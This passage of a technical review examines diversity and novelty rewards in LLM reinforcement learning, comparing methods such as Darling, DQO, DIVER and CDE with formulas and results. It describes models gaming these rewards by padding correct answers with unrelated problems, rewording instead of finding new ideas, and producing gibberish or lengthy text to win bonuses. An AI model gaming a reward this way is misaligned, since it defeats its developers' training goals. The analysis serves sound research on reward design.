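| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 29% |

The determinant produced eleven cities rather than four, but three of the eleven accounted for 86% of the answers. The chance of a repeat therefore fell only from 38% to 29%.

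When diversity was measured by average distance, New Orleans and Asheville dominated the recommendations. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which favors two widely separated clusters, but that may not fully explain it. If all cities were equally far apart, a model that chose evenly among four would earn a higher average distance than one that chose evenly between two. Two cities would score higher only if they were more than 1.5 times as far apart as the four. New Orleans and Asheville are both in the American South, so their embeddings are unlikely to be that far apart. The embedding also covered the reason for each recommendation, so a model could earn some diversity reward by recommending New Orleans for its music in one answer and for its food in another.

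*Forty Shades of Blue* contains a subtler example. The researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. Before training, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training with MoDA, it named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. A reader gets more suggestions, but the four titles containing "night" suggest that the model was partly varying the words of a title rather than drawing on a wider range of famous books.

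### New problems that need the same solution

Some training systems reward a model for inventing unfamiliar problems. In R-Zero, one copy of a language model (the Challenger) writes maths questions and another copy (the Solver) learns from them. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's attempts agree on one answer, which suggests that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. It loses reward when its question shares wording with many others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that this penalty fell during training while the questions became more alike in substance.

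Suppose one question asks how many chickens and rabbits are in a yard with 10 heads and 28 legs. Another asks how many motorcycles and cars are in a car park with 10 vehicles and 28 wheels. The questions share few word sequences, but the Solver needs the same equations for both:

$$x+y=10,\qquad 2x+4y=28$$

R-Zero also compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can reuse last round's questions without penalty.

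Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent to one from an earlier round. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. Some of this rise may come from the counting method. GPT-4o compared each question with the three most similar ones in a growing history, so matches could become more likely even if the Challenger's questions stayed just as varied. But the method can't explain all of the rise, because the same measure fell from 59% to 53% under the researchers' own system, R-Diverse.

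R-Diverse translates each question into a short program with generic variable names and compares the embeddings of these programs. The chicken and car questions then have almost identical embeddings. R-Diverse also stores questions from earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average maths score peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, close to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Diverse reached 52.6 after five rounds. Its score was 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the comparison of programs, so both seem to have helped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's score fell much less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

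Repetition may not be the only cause of R-Zero's decline. The Solver also learns from its own majority answers, which can be wrong, and it may forget old skills, which R-Diverse tries to prevent by retraining it on some earlier questions. Even so, a system that only appears to produce new problems can lose most of its gains.

### Why cheap diversity comes first

Training can reinforce only what a model samples, and an idea with a probability of 1% rarely appears in a group of eight answers. If the idea leads to a correct answer only a quarter of the time, about 2% of groups contain a success to reinforce. New wording appears much more often. Even if a model's most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, 95% of 300-token answers will include at least one other token. Almost every group therefore contains differences in wording that a lexical reward can reinforce.

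Cui and colleagues' formula for a simplified policy gives a sense of the difference in speed. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p$ of answers and earns a bonus $b$. Its advantage over the average answer, before any rescaling, is $b(1-p)$, so one update raises its score by

$$\Delta z=\eta\,b\,p(1-p)$$

If both earn the same bonus, a feature found in half of all answers gains 25 times as much per update as an idea found in 1% of them. A semantic reward removes the bonus for rewording, so rewording no longer competes with the rare idea. But the model still has to sample the idea before training can reinforce it.

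Superficial changes also work on more prompts than substantive ones. A remark about difficulty can follow any maths problem, while a symmetry argument helps with only some of them. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 256 maths problems, and a habit that earns a small reward on every problem is reinforced across the whole batch.

Superficial changes are also less risky. A model that rewords a familiar solution will probably still get the right answer, while a model that tries an unfamiliar method may fail and earn nothing. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) makes the related point that a diversity reward is much easier to earn than a correctness reward, especially on hard problems. If every answer in a group is wrong and wrong answers can still earn the bonus, training reinforces only diversity and can produce novel but useless answers.

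The models may already have been adding irrelevant text before they were trained with a diversity reward. Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both started from base models, which have learned to continue text but not necessarily to stop after answering a question. Textbooks and worksheets often follow one solved problem with another, so these models may have added problems and comments quite often from the start. The diversity reward would then only have had to strengthen an existing tendency. Counting such additions in the base models' answers would test this directly.

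### Where counting words did preserve ideas

On open-ended requests, lexical rewards can preserve variety in meaning as well as wording. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts, the reward for unshared four-word sequences left it with 3.59 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 2.08 under plain GRPO.

This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because the run with the word-sequence reward also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Plain GRPO without that division scored 2.28, so the reward itself added about 1.3 distinct answers. When both runs kept the division, the reward added about 0.7, raising the score from 2.08 to 2.79. Quality did not fall in either comparison. With the division left out of both runs, the model trained with the word-sequence reward won 71.9% of creative-writing comparisons against a fixed baseline, while plain GRPO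 won 68.1%.

The sampling argument can explain why the same reward worked better here than in maths. The untrained model already gave 5.28 distinct answers out of ten, so a typical group of eight would have contained several ideas, and the reward only had to keep training from eliminating them. The score still fell to 3.59 by the end of training, so the reward slowed the loss of ideas but did not prevent it.

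Wording is a better guide to ideas in open-ended requests than in maths problems. A recommendation for Bellroy will share few word sequences with one for Amazon, because the shops have different products and selling points. But two solutions to a maths problem may share most of their equations even if they differ at a crucial step, and a model can describe the same method in many different ways.

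Li and colleagues also checked quality differently for chat prompts, using a learned reward model that scored the whole answer, so a page of irrelevant reflections could lower the score. In Chen and colleagues' work on GSM8K, the irrelevant problems disappeared after they switched to such a judge, which suggests that scoring the whole answer matters a great deal. Li and colleagues could test this by keeping the word-sequence reward in maths and having a judge score the whole solution.

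## Which reward designs tie diversity to quality?

The safest designs reward diversity only when an answer is also good. They either multiply the two scores or withhold the diversity bonus from answers that fail a quality check (gating). Adding the scores can work almost as well if the bonus is small compared with the differences in quality. Every design depends on its quality check, so a model can still get the bonus by varying whatever the check doesn't measure.

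### Eight jokes and three formulas

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt asking for a joke. Six use the same pun and have a quality of 0.8 each, one is a different joke with a quality of 0.5, and one is gibberish with a quality of 0.2. If an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, each pun scores 2/7 for diversity, while the different joke and the gibberish each score 1.

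The table gives the reward for each kind of output. The number in brackets is the advantage, here the reward minus the group's average.

| Reward | Shared pun | Different joke | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.80 (+0.11) | 0.50 (−0.19) | 0.20 (−0.49) |
| Quality + diversity | 1.09 (−0.07) | 1.50 (+0.35) | 1.20 (+0.05) |
| Quality × diversity | 0.23 (−0.03) | 0.50 (+0.24) | 0.20 (−0.06) |
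| Quality, plus diversity if quality is at least 0.4 | 1.09 (+0.06) | 1.50 (+0.47) | 0.20 (−0.83) |

When the reward measures only quality, training makes the different joke less likely. Adding a diversity bonus makes it more likely, but also makes the gibberish more likely and the good pun less likely. Multiplying quality by diversity makes the gibberish less likely, but its reward is only slightly below the average. Gating the bonus on quality gives the gibberish no bonus, so its reward falls far below the average.

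Multiplying diversity by quality can reward gibberish more than a repeated joke. If seven jokes share a pun and the eighth output is gibberish, each joke has a diversity of 1/7 and a reward of 0.11, while the gibberish still gets 0.20. Multiplication therefore protects least against gibberish when a model has nearly collapsed, which is when a diversity reward is most useful.

The result of multiplying quality by diversity also depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every quality score does not affect plain GRPO, which uses only differences between rewards, but in the original group of eight it would raise the product to 0.51 for the pun and 1.20 for the gibberish. This matters for learned reward models because training on comparisons fixes only the differences between their scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Verifiable rewards avoid this problem because a wrong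 answer has a quality of 0, which makes its product 0 whatever its diversity, so multiplying has the same effect as gating.

The weak point of a gate is its threshold. At 0.6 it would also deny the bonus to the different joke, whose advantage would fall to −0.40, lower than with no diversity reward at all. *Forty Shades of Blue* sets a separate threshold for each prompt:

$$\tau=s_{\min}+a\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

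Here $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average quality scores, and $a$ is a constant. For the eight jokes, $a=1$ gives a threshold of 0.31, which admits the different joke and excludes the gibberish. Answers below the threshold still get a quality reward, so the model can learn to improve them. But a relative threshold can't be used to identify prompts for which every answer is bad. If all the scores are equally low, the threshold drops to the same level and every answer passes.

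Addition can also work if diversity has a smaller weight. If the developer multiplies diversity by $w$ before adding it, the different joke outscores the pun once $w$ exceeds 0.42, and the gibberish does so once $w$ exceeds 0.84. Any weight between those values ranks the different joke first and the gibberish last, but the safe range varies from prompt to prompt. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a setting for the level of diversity, and training was unstable at both 0.3 and 0.7. When the level was too high, the model pursued diversity at the expense of correct solutions.

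### Darling

Darling, the method of Li and colleagues, multiplies quality by diversity in meaning, which a trained classifier measures within each group of eight answers:

$$r_i=\text{quality}_i\times\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Div}_i)$$

where Norm scales diversity to lie between 0 and 1. The quality score comes from a learned reward model for chat prompts and from an answer-checking program for maths. Darling also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only through noise, the division would blow up those tiny differences into advantages of ordinary size.

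The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 chat prompts. The win rates below come from GPT-4o, which compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline.

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Win rate, general requests | Win rate, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| Llama 8B, Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |
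| Llama 70B, untrained | 2.95 | 44.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 89.7% |
| Llama 70B, Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% | 91.2% |

With Darling, both models kept or increased the variety they had before this round of training, and also won more comparisons. But for the 8B model, much of the gain in win rate comes from leaving out GRPO's division step. GRPO without that step won 52.6% on general requests and 68.1% on creative writing, so the diversity reward accounts for the other 2.6 and 0.7 points. The gain in variety is more clearly due to the diversity reward, because GRPO without the division gave only 2.28 distinct answers. On hard maths and coding prompts, Darling won 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%, a difference that may be due to chance.

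The classifier used to compute the reward and the one used to count distinct answers were trained on the same human labels, so they may make the same mistakes. A model that learned to exploit the first could also score well on the second without producing more distinct answers.

Competition maths provides a test that involves neither classifier. Compared with GRPO, Darling raised average pass@128 by 7.6 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 10.2 points for Qwen3-14B-Base, and pass@1 by 3.5 and 3.9 points. (The paper's text gives 1.9 for the larger model's pass@1 gain, but its full results average to 3.9.) The largest gains were on HMMT, a set of 30 hard problems. The smaller model's pass@128 there was 27.1% before training, 26.7% after GRPO and 39.2% after Darling, a gain of roughly four problems.

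Li and colleagues also tried adding the scores instead of multiplying them, after subtracting the mean from each and dividing by its standard deviation. Addition did nearly as well. The 8B model gave 5.23 distinct answers with addition and 5.49 with multiplication. It won 69.2% of creative-writing comparisons with addition and 68.8% with multiplication. On general requests, it won 53.2% with addition and 55.2% with multiplication.

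The eight jokes suggest why. If we normalise both scores within the group and add them, the different joke gets +0.83, the pun −0.04 and the gibberish −0.60. The gibberish is so much worse than the rest of the group that its low normalised quality outweighs its high diversity. The researchers preferred multiplication mostly because it needs no weights or rescaling. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses the same product as a baseline, with an optional third factor for distance from a reference set of responses.

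### DQO and the size of the bonus

DQO, the determinant-based method of Chen and colleagues, adds its diversity score to the quality scores. For $k$ answers to a prompt, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k}r(y_i)+\alpha\log\det(L+\gamma I)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

where $L$ holds the similarities between the answers' embeddings, $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity, and $\gamma$ is normally 1. To assign credit, the method asks how much the determinant would change without each answer:

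$$b_i=\alpha\log\frac{\det(L+\gamma I)}{\det(L_{-i}+\gamma I)}$$

$L_{-i}$ is the same matrix with answer $i$ left out. A duplicate therefore earns less than an original answer, even in a varied group.

The term $\gamma I$ limits how much originality can earn. In a group of four, the gap in $b_i$ is widest between an answer unrelated to the other three and an answer in a group of identical copies:

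$$\alpha\log\frac{1+\gamma}{1+\gamma-\frac{3}{3+\gamma}}$$

At $\alpha=\gamma=1$ the maximum gap is 0.47. Quality scores reach at most about 1, so an original but worthless answer can't score as high as an excellent copy. At $\gamma=0.1$ the maximum gap is 2.12, and the worthless answer can easily score as high. The table lists this maximum beside the results on general instructions.

| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Most that originality can add | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality |
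|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 69% | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 71% | 6.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 69% | 6.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 83% | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 84% | 6.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 96% | 3.44 |

Quality holds up while the maximum stays below 1, dips slightly at 1.06 and collapses at 2.12. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and the paper elsewhere reports 5.92 for the setting that scores 6.56 here, so small differences may be noise. But the collapse is far too large to be noise, and it occurs where the arithmetic predicts a problem.

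The damage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With $\alpha=2$, reducing $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.1 lowered single-try accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%, but the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%. With $\alpha=1$, the same change lowered single-try accuracy by 3 points and raised the ten-try figure from 91.2% to 93.9%. The acceptable amount of diversity therefore depends partly on how many answers a user can check.

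With the default settings, DQO did slightly better than quality-only training on general instructions, scoring 5.92 for quality against 5.65. On GSM8K, the two were level with one try, and DQO was 3.3 points ahead with ten. An entropy-based method did a little better than DQO on GSM8K, scoring 77.0% with one try and 92.6% with ten, but it scored only 4.71 for quality on general instructions.

### What the quality check reads

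When a program checked only the final answer, DQO's model solved the problem and then wrote about something unrelated. Extra text of this kind raises the total reward whenever

$$\Delta b>-\Delta r$$

that is, whenever the diversity bonus gains more than the quality score loses. A check of the final answer sets $\Delta r$ to zero, so any gain in diversity is profit. A reward model that reads the whole answer can mark it down for an irrelevant ending. Because the bonus has a limit, a moderate deduction is enough to make the extra text a loss.

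Multiplying diversity by quality, or gating it on correctness, would not have prevented this padding, because the padded answer is correct and gets full quality. Li and colleagues' word-sequence reward also multiplied the two, and it led to the same padding. Their semantic classifier is harder to exploit this way because it only labels each pair of answers as same or different. Once an answer is labeled different from the other seven, its diversity score is at the maximum, and more text can't raise it.

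If a learned reward model replaces the program, it may give a high score to a fluent solution with a wrong result. Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation of DQO. A developer could combine the two checks by requiring a correct final answer and deducting for irrelevant text.

### Which answers should earn the bonus?

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, is a gate for maths problems. Each answer's reward is

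$$r_i'=r_i+\lambda\,c_i\,\min(d_i,\sigma)$$

where $r_i$ and $c_i$ are both 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $d_i$ is diversity and $\sigma$ is a cap. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during training, so the model explores more at first. One version measures diversity by overlap in word sequences, and another by the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer.

The researchers compared four ways of paying the bonus:

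| Who gets the bonus | Response length | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Under control | Best |
| Wrong answers only | Exploded | Fell severely |
| All answers | Exploded | Fell severely |
| All answers, with a length penalty | Explosion contained | Still poor |

The length penalty removed the most visible symptom, but the model could still earn reward for wrong answers by making them different.

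A small $\lambda$ wouldn't have solved this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong and wrong answers can earn the bonus, their rewards are $\lambda d_i$ (ignoring the cap), and the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda d_i-\lambda\bar d}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(d)}=\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\mathrm{std}(d)}$$

On problems the model can't solve, the weight on the diversity bonus cancels out, so training pushes toward diversity at full strength however small the bonus is. If only correct answers receive the bonus, all eight rewards for such a problem are zero, and the problem has no effect on training.

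The same cancellation occurs when all eight answers are *correct*, and the gate doesn't prevent it. Reducing $\lambda$ late in training has no effect on those groups either. The cap helps because answers that all reach it get equal rewards.

The paper's bonus can change the best policy, although the paper offers a theorem that it doesn't. The bonus is made of changes in diversity from one token to the next, which over a whole answer add up to the diversity of the finished text, apart from a discount factor. It therefore acts as an ordinary bonus for diversity, and two correct answers that used to earn the same reward now earn different rewards. The failed versions of DIVER show in practice that the theorem gives no protection.

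*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* tested measuring diversity over only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of each answer, which might discourage padding, but performance was better with the full text. Averaged over six maths tests, the two versions of DIVER, the paper's method, scored 42.3% and 43.0%, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with Clip-Higher. This modest gain shows that a simple measure of wording or formulas can be useful when only correct answers earn the bonus.

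### Choosing pairs

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DivPO, a method that uses diversity to select training examples rather than adding it to a score. DivPO samples several answers to a prompt and separates the high-reward answers from the low-reward ones. The most diverse high-reward answer becomes the preferred example, and the least diverse low-reward answer becomes the rejected one. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

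DivPO is also a gate, so its results depend on the threshold. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would select the different joke over the gibberish. With a cut-off of 0.6, it would select a pun and might reject the different joke. Chen and colleagues point out that DivPO's usual measures of diversity, such as an answer's probability or its word counts, are also fairly superficial.

DivPO can train a model on a fixed set of answers or on new ones sampled from the current model. New answers usually give better performance, but they make collapse more likely because the training data becomes less varied as the model's outputs do. *Diverse Preference Optimization* reports that DivPO was effective in both cases.

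Li and colleagues found that DivPO produced 4.34 distinct answers out of ten, compared with 2.08 for GRPO, but won fewer comparisons on general requests (43.5% versus 48.7%). One possible reason is that each DivPO training pair uses only two of the sampled answers, whereas GRPO learns from all of them.

### Rewarding rare correct strategies

Another approach is to reduce the reward for repetition. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each answer's reward by its total similarity to the rest of the group:

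$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i}{1+\sum_{j\neq i}s(y_i,y_j)}$$

The similarity $s$ comes from embeddings. If the six puns have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to everything else, each pun earns $0.8/6$, or 0.13, and the gibberish earns 0.20. The formula is therefore even less safe than Darling's product when quality is a matter of degree. In maths, a wrong answer's reward is normally zero, so dividing it has no effect.

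The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 maths problems, with six answers per problem. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 54.8% under GRPO to 56.7%. This is weak evidence, because almost all of the gain comes from two more correct answers on a 30-problem test and one more on a 40-problem test. The researchers also acknowledge that the method relies on embeddings to capture the relevant kind of similarity.

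Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use a language model to sort solutions by strategy. The judge reads all eight attempts at a problem and groups them by high-level method, with instructions to ignore differences in intermediate steps. Training then uses the advantage

$$A_i'=\frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $f_i$ is the number of attempts that use the same strategy as attempt $i$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

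Suppose four attempts solve a problem with coordinates, one solves it by symmetry and three fail. With $\alpha=1$, the symmetry solution has an advantage of 0.77 and each coordinate solution has an advantage of 0.19. The four coordinate solutions together count as much as the symmetry solution, so a common method should crowd out a rare one more slowly than usual.

The weight also applies to failures. If the three failed attempts share a strategy of their own, each has an advantage of −0.43, compared with −1.29 if they use three different strategies. The method therefore penalizes an unusual failed attempt more than a common mistake, which may discourage exploration. If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage is zero and the method does not encourage variety, whereas DIVER applies its diversity reward at full strength on those problems.

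Hu, Wang and colleagues score each model by its average pass@k over all $k$ up to 64. On two years of AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 after training with the new advantage. The gains over GRPO were smaller in physics (0.236 against 0.228) and medical diagnosis (0.564 against 0.560).

They also checked for variety directly, which few other projects have done. For 20 hard AIME problems, they collected human solutions and grouped those that shared a core idea into a single method. They then counted how many of these methods appeared among the correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more methods than the original model on four problems, and the two tied on the other 16. On one geometry problem, coverage rose from two of the five known methods to all five.

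This is the right kind of measurement, because rewording a solution can't raise it. But the evidence is thin, because even if the two models were equally good, one of them would lead on all four untied problems about one time in eight. The comparison is also with the model before this experiment's training. A comparison with plain GRPO would show how much the reward for rare strategies contributed.

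### Literary translation

Translation has an unusual advantage, since a human translation is available as a standard for the whole text. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-14B to translate books between English and both Turkish and German. Their reward is a weighted sum:

$$R=0.3\,R_{\mathrm{BLEU}}+0.4\,R_{\mathrm{COMET}}+0.2\,R_{\mathrm{div}}+0.1\,R_{\mathrm{len}}$$

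BLEU measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of the human translation, and COMET uses a neural network to estimate translation quality. The diversity term rewards a translation for sharing few word sequences with the other samples.

In early experiments the model made its translations much longer, since longer texts contain more unique word sequences. The researchers therefore added the length term:

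$$R_{\mathrm{len}}=\max\left(-\left|\ln\frac{l_{\mathrm{gen}}}{l_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right|,\,-2\right)$$

Here $l_{\mathrm{gen}}$ and $l_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the word counts of the model's translation and the human one. A translation twice or half as long as the human one gets −0.69, which lowers the reward by 0.07 after weighting. Accuracy remained poor with DIVER's length penalty, but this reward also has terms that compare the content with a good translation.

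An ablation isolated the diversity term by replacing it with a constant zero and keeping the other weights. For German-to-English translation, including the real term raised the vocabulary variety score from 113.7 to 127.1, lowered BLEU from 28.45 to 27.62 and left COMET almost unchanged. The vocabulary variety score is the average length of a stretch of text whose word variety stays above a set level.

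The English-to-Turkish experiments also used different reward weights. When diversity had a weight of 0.6 and the two quality terms had 0.15 each, BLEU fell from 9.04 to 3.34 and COMET from 0.805 to 0.766. The model chose varied Turkish words that had little to do with the human translation.

The vocabulary scores in that experiment varied erratically with the diversity weight: 133 at 0.1, 1,086 at 0.2, 182 at 0.3 and 958 at 0.6. The other weights also changed slightly between some runs. Each setting had only one run, so the very high scores in Turkish may be partly an accident of training or of the measure.

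### Mistakes by the classifier and the judge

None of these formulas can correct a mistaken score. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the gibberish joke a quality of 0.6. Its product is then 0.60, the highest in the group, and it easily passes a gate at 0.4. A diversity reward makes such mistakes more harmful, because an odd output that the reward model overrates gets the full bonus, whereas a common one gets only part of it. Reward models are probably also less reliable on odd outputs, because few appear in their training data. The problem is most serious for jokes, stories and advice, because no program can confirm that an answer is good.

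The meaning classifier has a similar weakness. Darling's classifier agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs, but those pairs came from models that had not been trained against it. Over thousands of training steps, a policy could learn wordings that the classifier wrongly labels as different, which would lower the classifier's accuracy. Checking a fresh sample of the policy's answers by hand every few hundred steps would reveal this.

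A judge that sorts solutions by strategy may be harder to fool with new wording, but Hu, Wang and colleagues warn that it can misclassify solutions when strategies overlap. It also compares only the attempts in one group, so a model could use the same two strategies on every problem and still appear varied.

The evaluations also rely mostly on automated scores. GPT-4o produced Darling's win rates on general requests and creative writing, and Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör leave human ratings of their translations to future work. Readers may well prefer the more varied outputs, but these experiments didn't test whether they do.

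## Does a novelty bonus help a model solve more problems?

A novelty bonus can help a model solve slightly more problems if developers limit it, for example by capping it and phasing it out. The largest reported gains come from giving the bonus to a separate copy of the model, then using that copy's correct answers to train the model that people will use, but some of the published figures for that experiment look unreliable. There is little evidence that the extra successes come from new methods rather than from more reliable use of old ones.

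### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions or only makes it quicker to find solutions it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. In one of their runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

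Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that each model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems from the untrained model and 23 of 25 from the trained model. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's did not close the gap at large numbers of tries, so added randomness alone doesn't recover the lost solutions.

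*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model solved only after training if it always chose its most likely token. With random sampling, the untrained model solved each of them within 64 tries, with an average success rate of 23.5% per try.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid of an untrained model and its trained version. At each step they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. Otherwise it sampled from the untrained model. The table gives scores on 120 AIME problems.

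| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the untrained model disappears by 256 tries, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid keeps most of the gain in pass@1 and beats the trained model at 256 tries, so a model can become more accurate without losing so much range. The hybrid's lead over the untrained model at 256 tries could be due to chance. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain in pass@1.

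The best evidence on the other side comes from problems that a model never solves before training. A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from these problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, then switched to rewarding them only for passing every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Success then rose suddenly, and pass@k ended nearly 100 percentage points above the starting model's. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, so the model seems to have gained a real ability to solve these problems.

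Easier practice problems can also help. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard search puzzles learned to solve hard ones that the original model could not. By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models examples of reasoning forward from the start of a problem, backward from the end, or both, and saw no new strategy emerge. Reinforcement learning taught the model that had seen both to choose between them. Models that had seen only one stopped improving at about 50% to 60% on harder problems.

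These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, but partial credit or easier problems can lead it step by step to new behavior. A novelty bonus that only correct answers can earn provides no such steps, so it can help only with problems the model sometimes solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that these are the problems ordinary training makes the model worse at, because the model settles on a common wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one.

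### What a higher pass@k proves

A higher pass@k doesn't show how a model reached the extra right answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries, and a 64% chance in 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting a problem only if at least a set share of the model's answers to it are correct. Varying its guesses also makes a model more likely to hit the right answer by luck. In 16 answers to an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' untrained model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, and the trained model gave 8.0.

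*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, trained models beat untrained ones at every number of tries up to 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. The result depends on how well the researchers judged the reasoning, which is hard to do by hand for so many answers.

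A model can also raise its pass@k by executing an old method more reliably. If it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes and its success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 5% per try, its chance of at least one success in 64 tries rises from 47% to 96%.

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails every try in a test. If it produces a correct solution once in 10,000 answers on average, only 2.5% of sets of 256 answers will contain one. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three related models 640 tries at each of 60 AIME problems, and found that training made some problems solvable and others unsolvable. Some of these changes could be chance, since a model that succeeds once in 640 tries on average will fail all 640 tries 37% of the time.

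Detecting new methods requires looking at the solutions. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) did this for the number puzzle Countdown by drawing each solution as a tree of operations, so that $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ has a different shape from $((a+b)\times c)-d$. After reinforcement learning, models succeeded with tree shapes that had not appeared in training. This is good evidence that they could combine familiar steps in new ways, though the models might also have produced those shapes occasionally before reinforcement learning.

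### Rewarding a model's own surprise

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), reward a model for answers that it finds surprising. The surprise of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$B(y)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Surprise depends on which tokens the model chose, whereas the entropy bonus at an uncertain step would be the same whatever the model wrote. If a model confidently writes a wrong number, its surprise is low.

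Gibberish is very surprising, so Dai and colleagues cap the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $\omega$ is a weight that shrinks during training, $\kappa$ sets the cap and $\alpha$ scales the surprise. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with $\omega=\alpha=1$ and $\kappa=2$:

| Answer | Surprise | Reward |
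|---|---|---|
| Right and expected | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Right and surprising | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong and unsure | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gibberish | 8.0 | −0.5 |

The bonus penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, as intended. The cap ensures that gibberish can't score higher than a right answer, but it still scores higher than an ordinary mistake. If all the answers in a group are wrong, training would therefore reinforce the gibberish. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse because it cancels the weight $\omega$ in such groups, as it did for DIVER's ungated bonus.

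That cancellation may help explain why the schedule for the bonus's weight, $\omega$, mattered, since reducing the weight gradually has no effect on a group of wrong answers until it reaches zero. With plain GRPO, average accuracy on four maths tests was 48.2%, and adding the bonus at a constant weight left it unchanged. Two schedules that reduced the weight gradually gave 48.7% and 49.7%, while keeping the weight high and then abruptly removing the bonus gave 50.6%.

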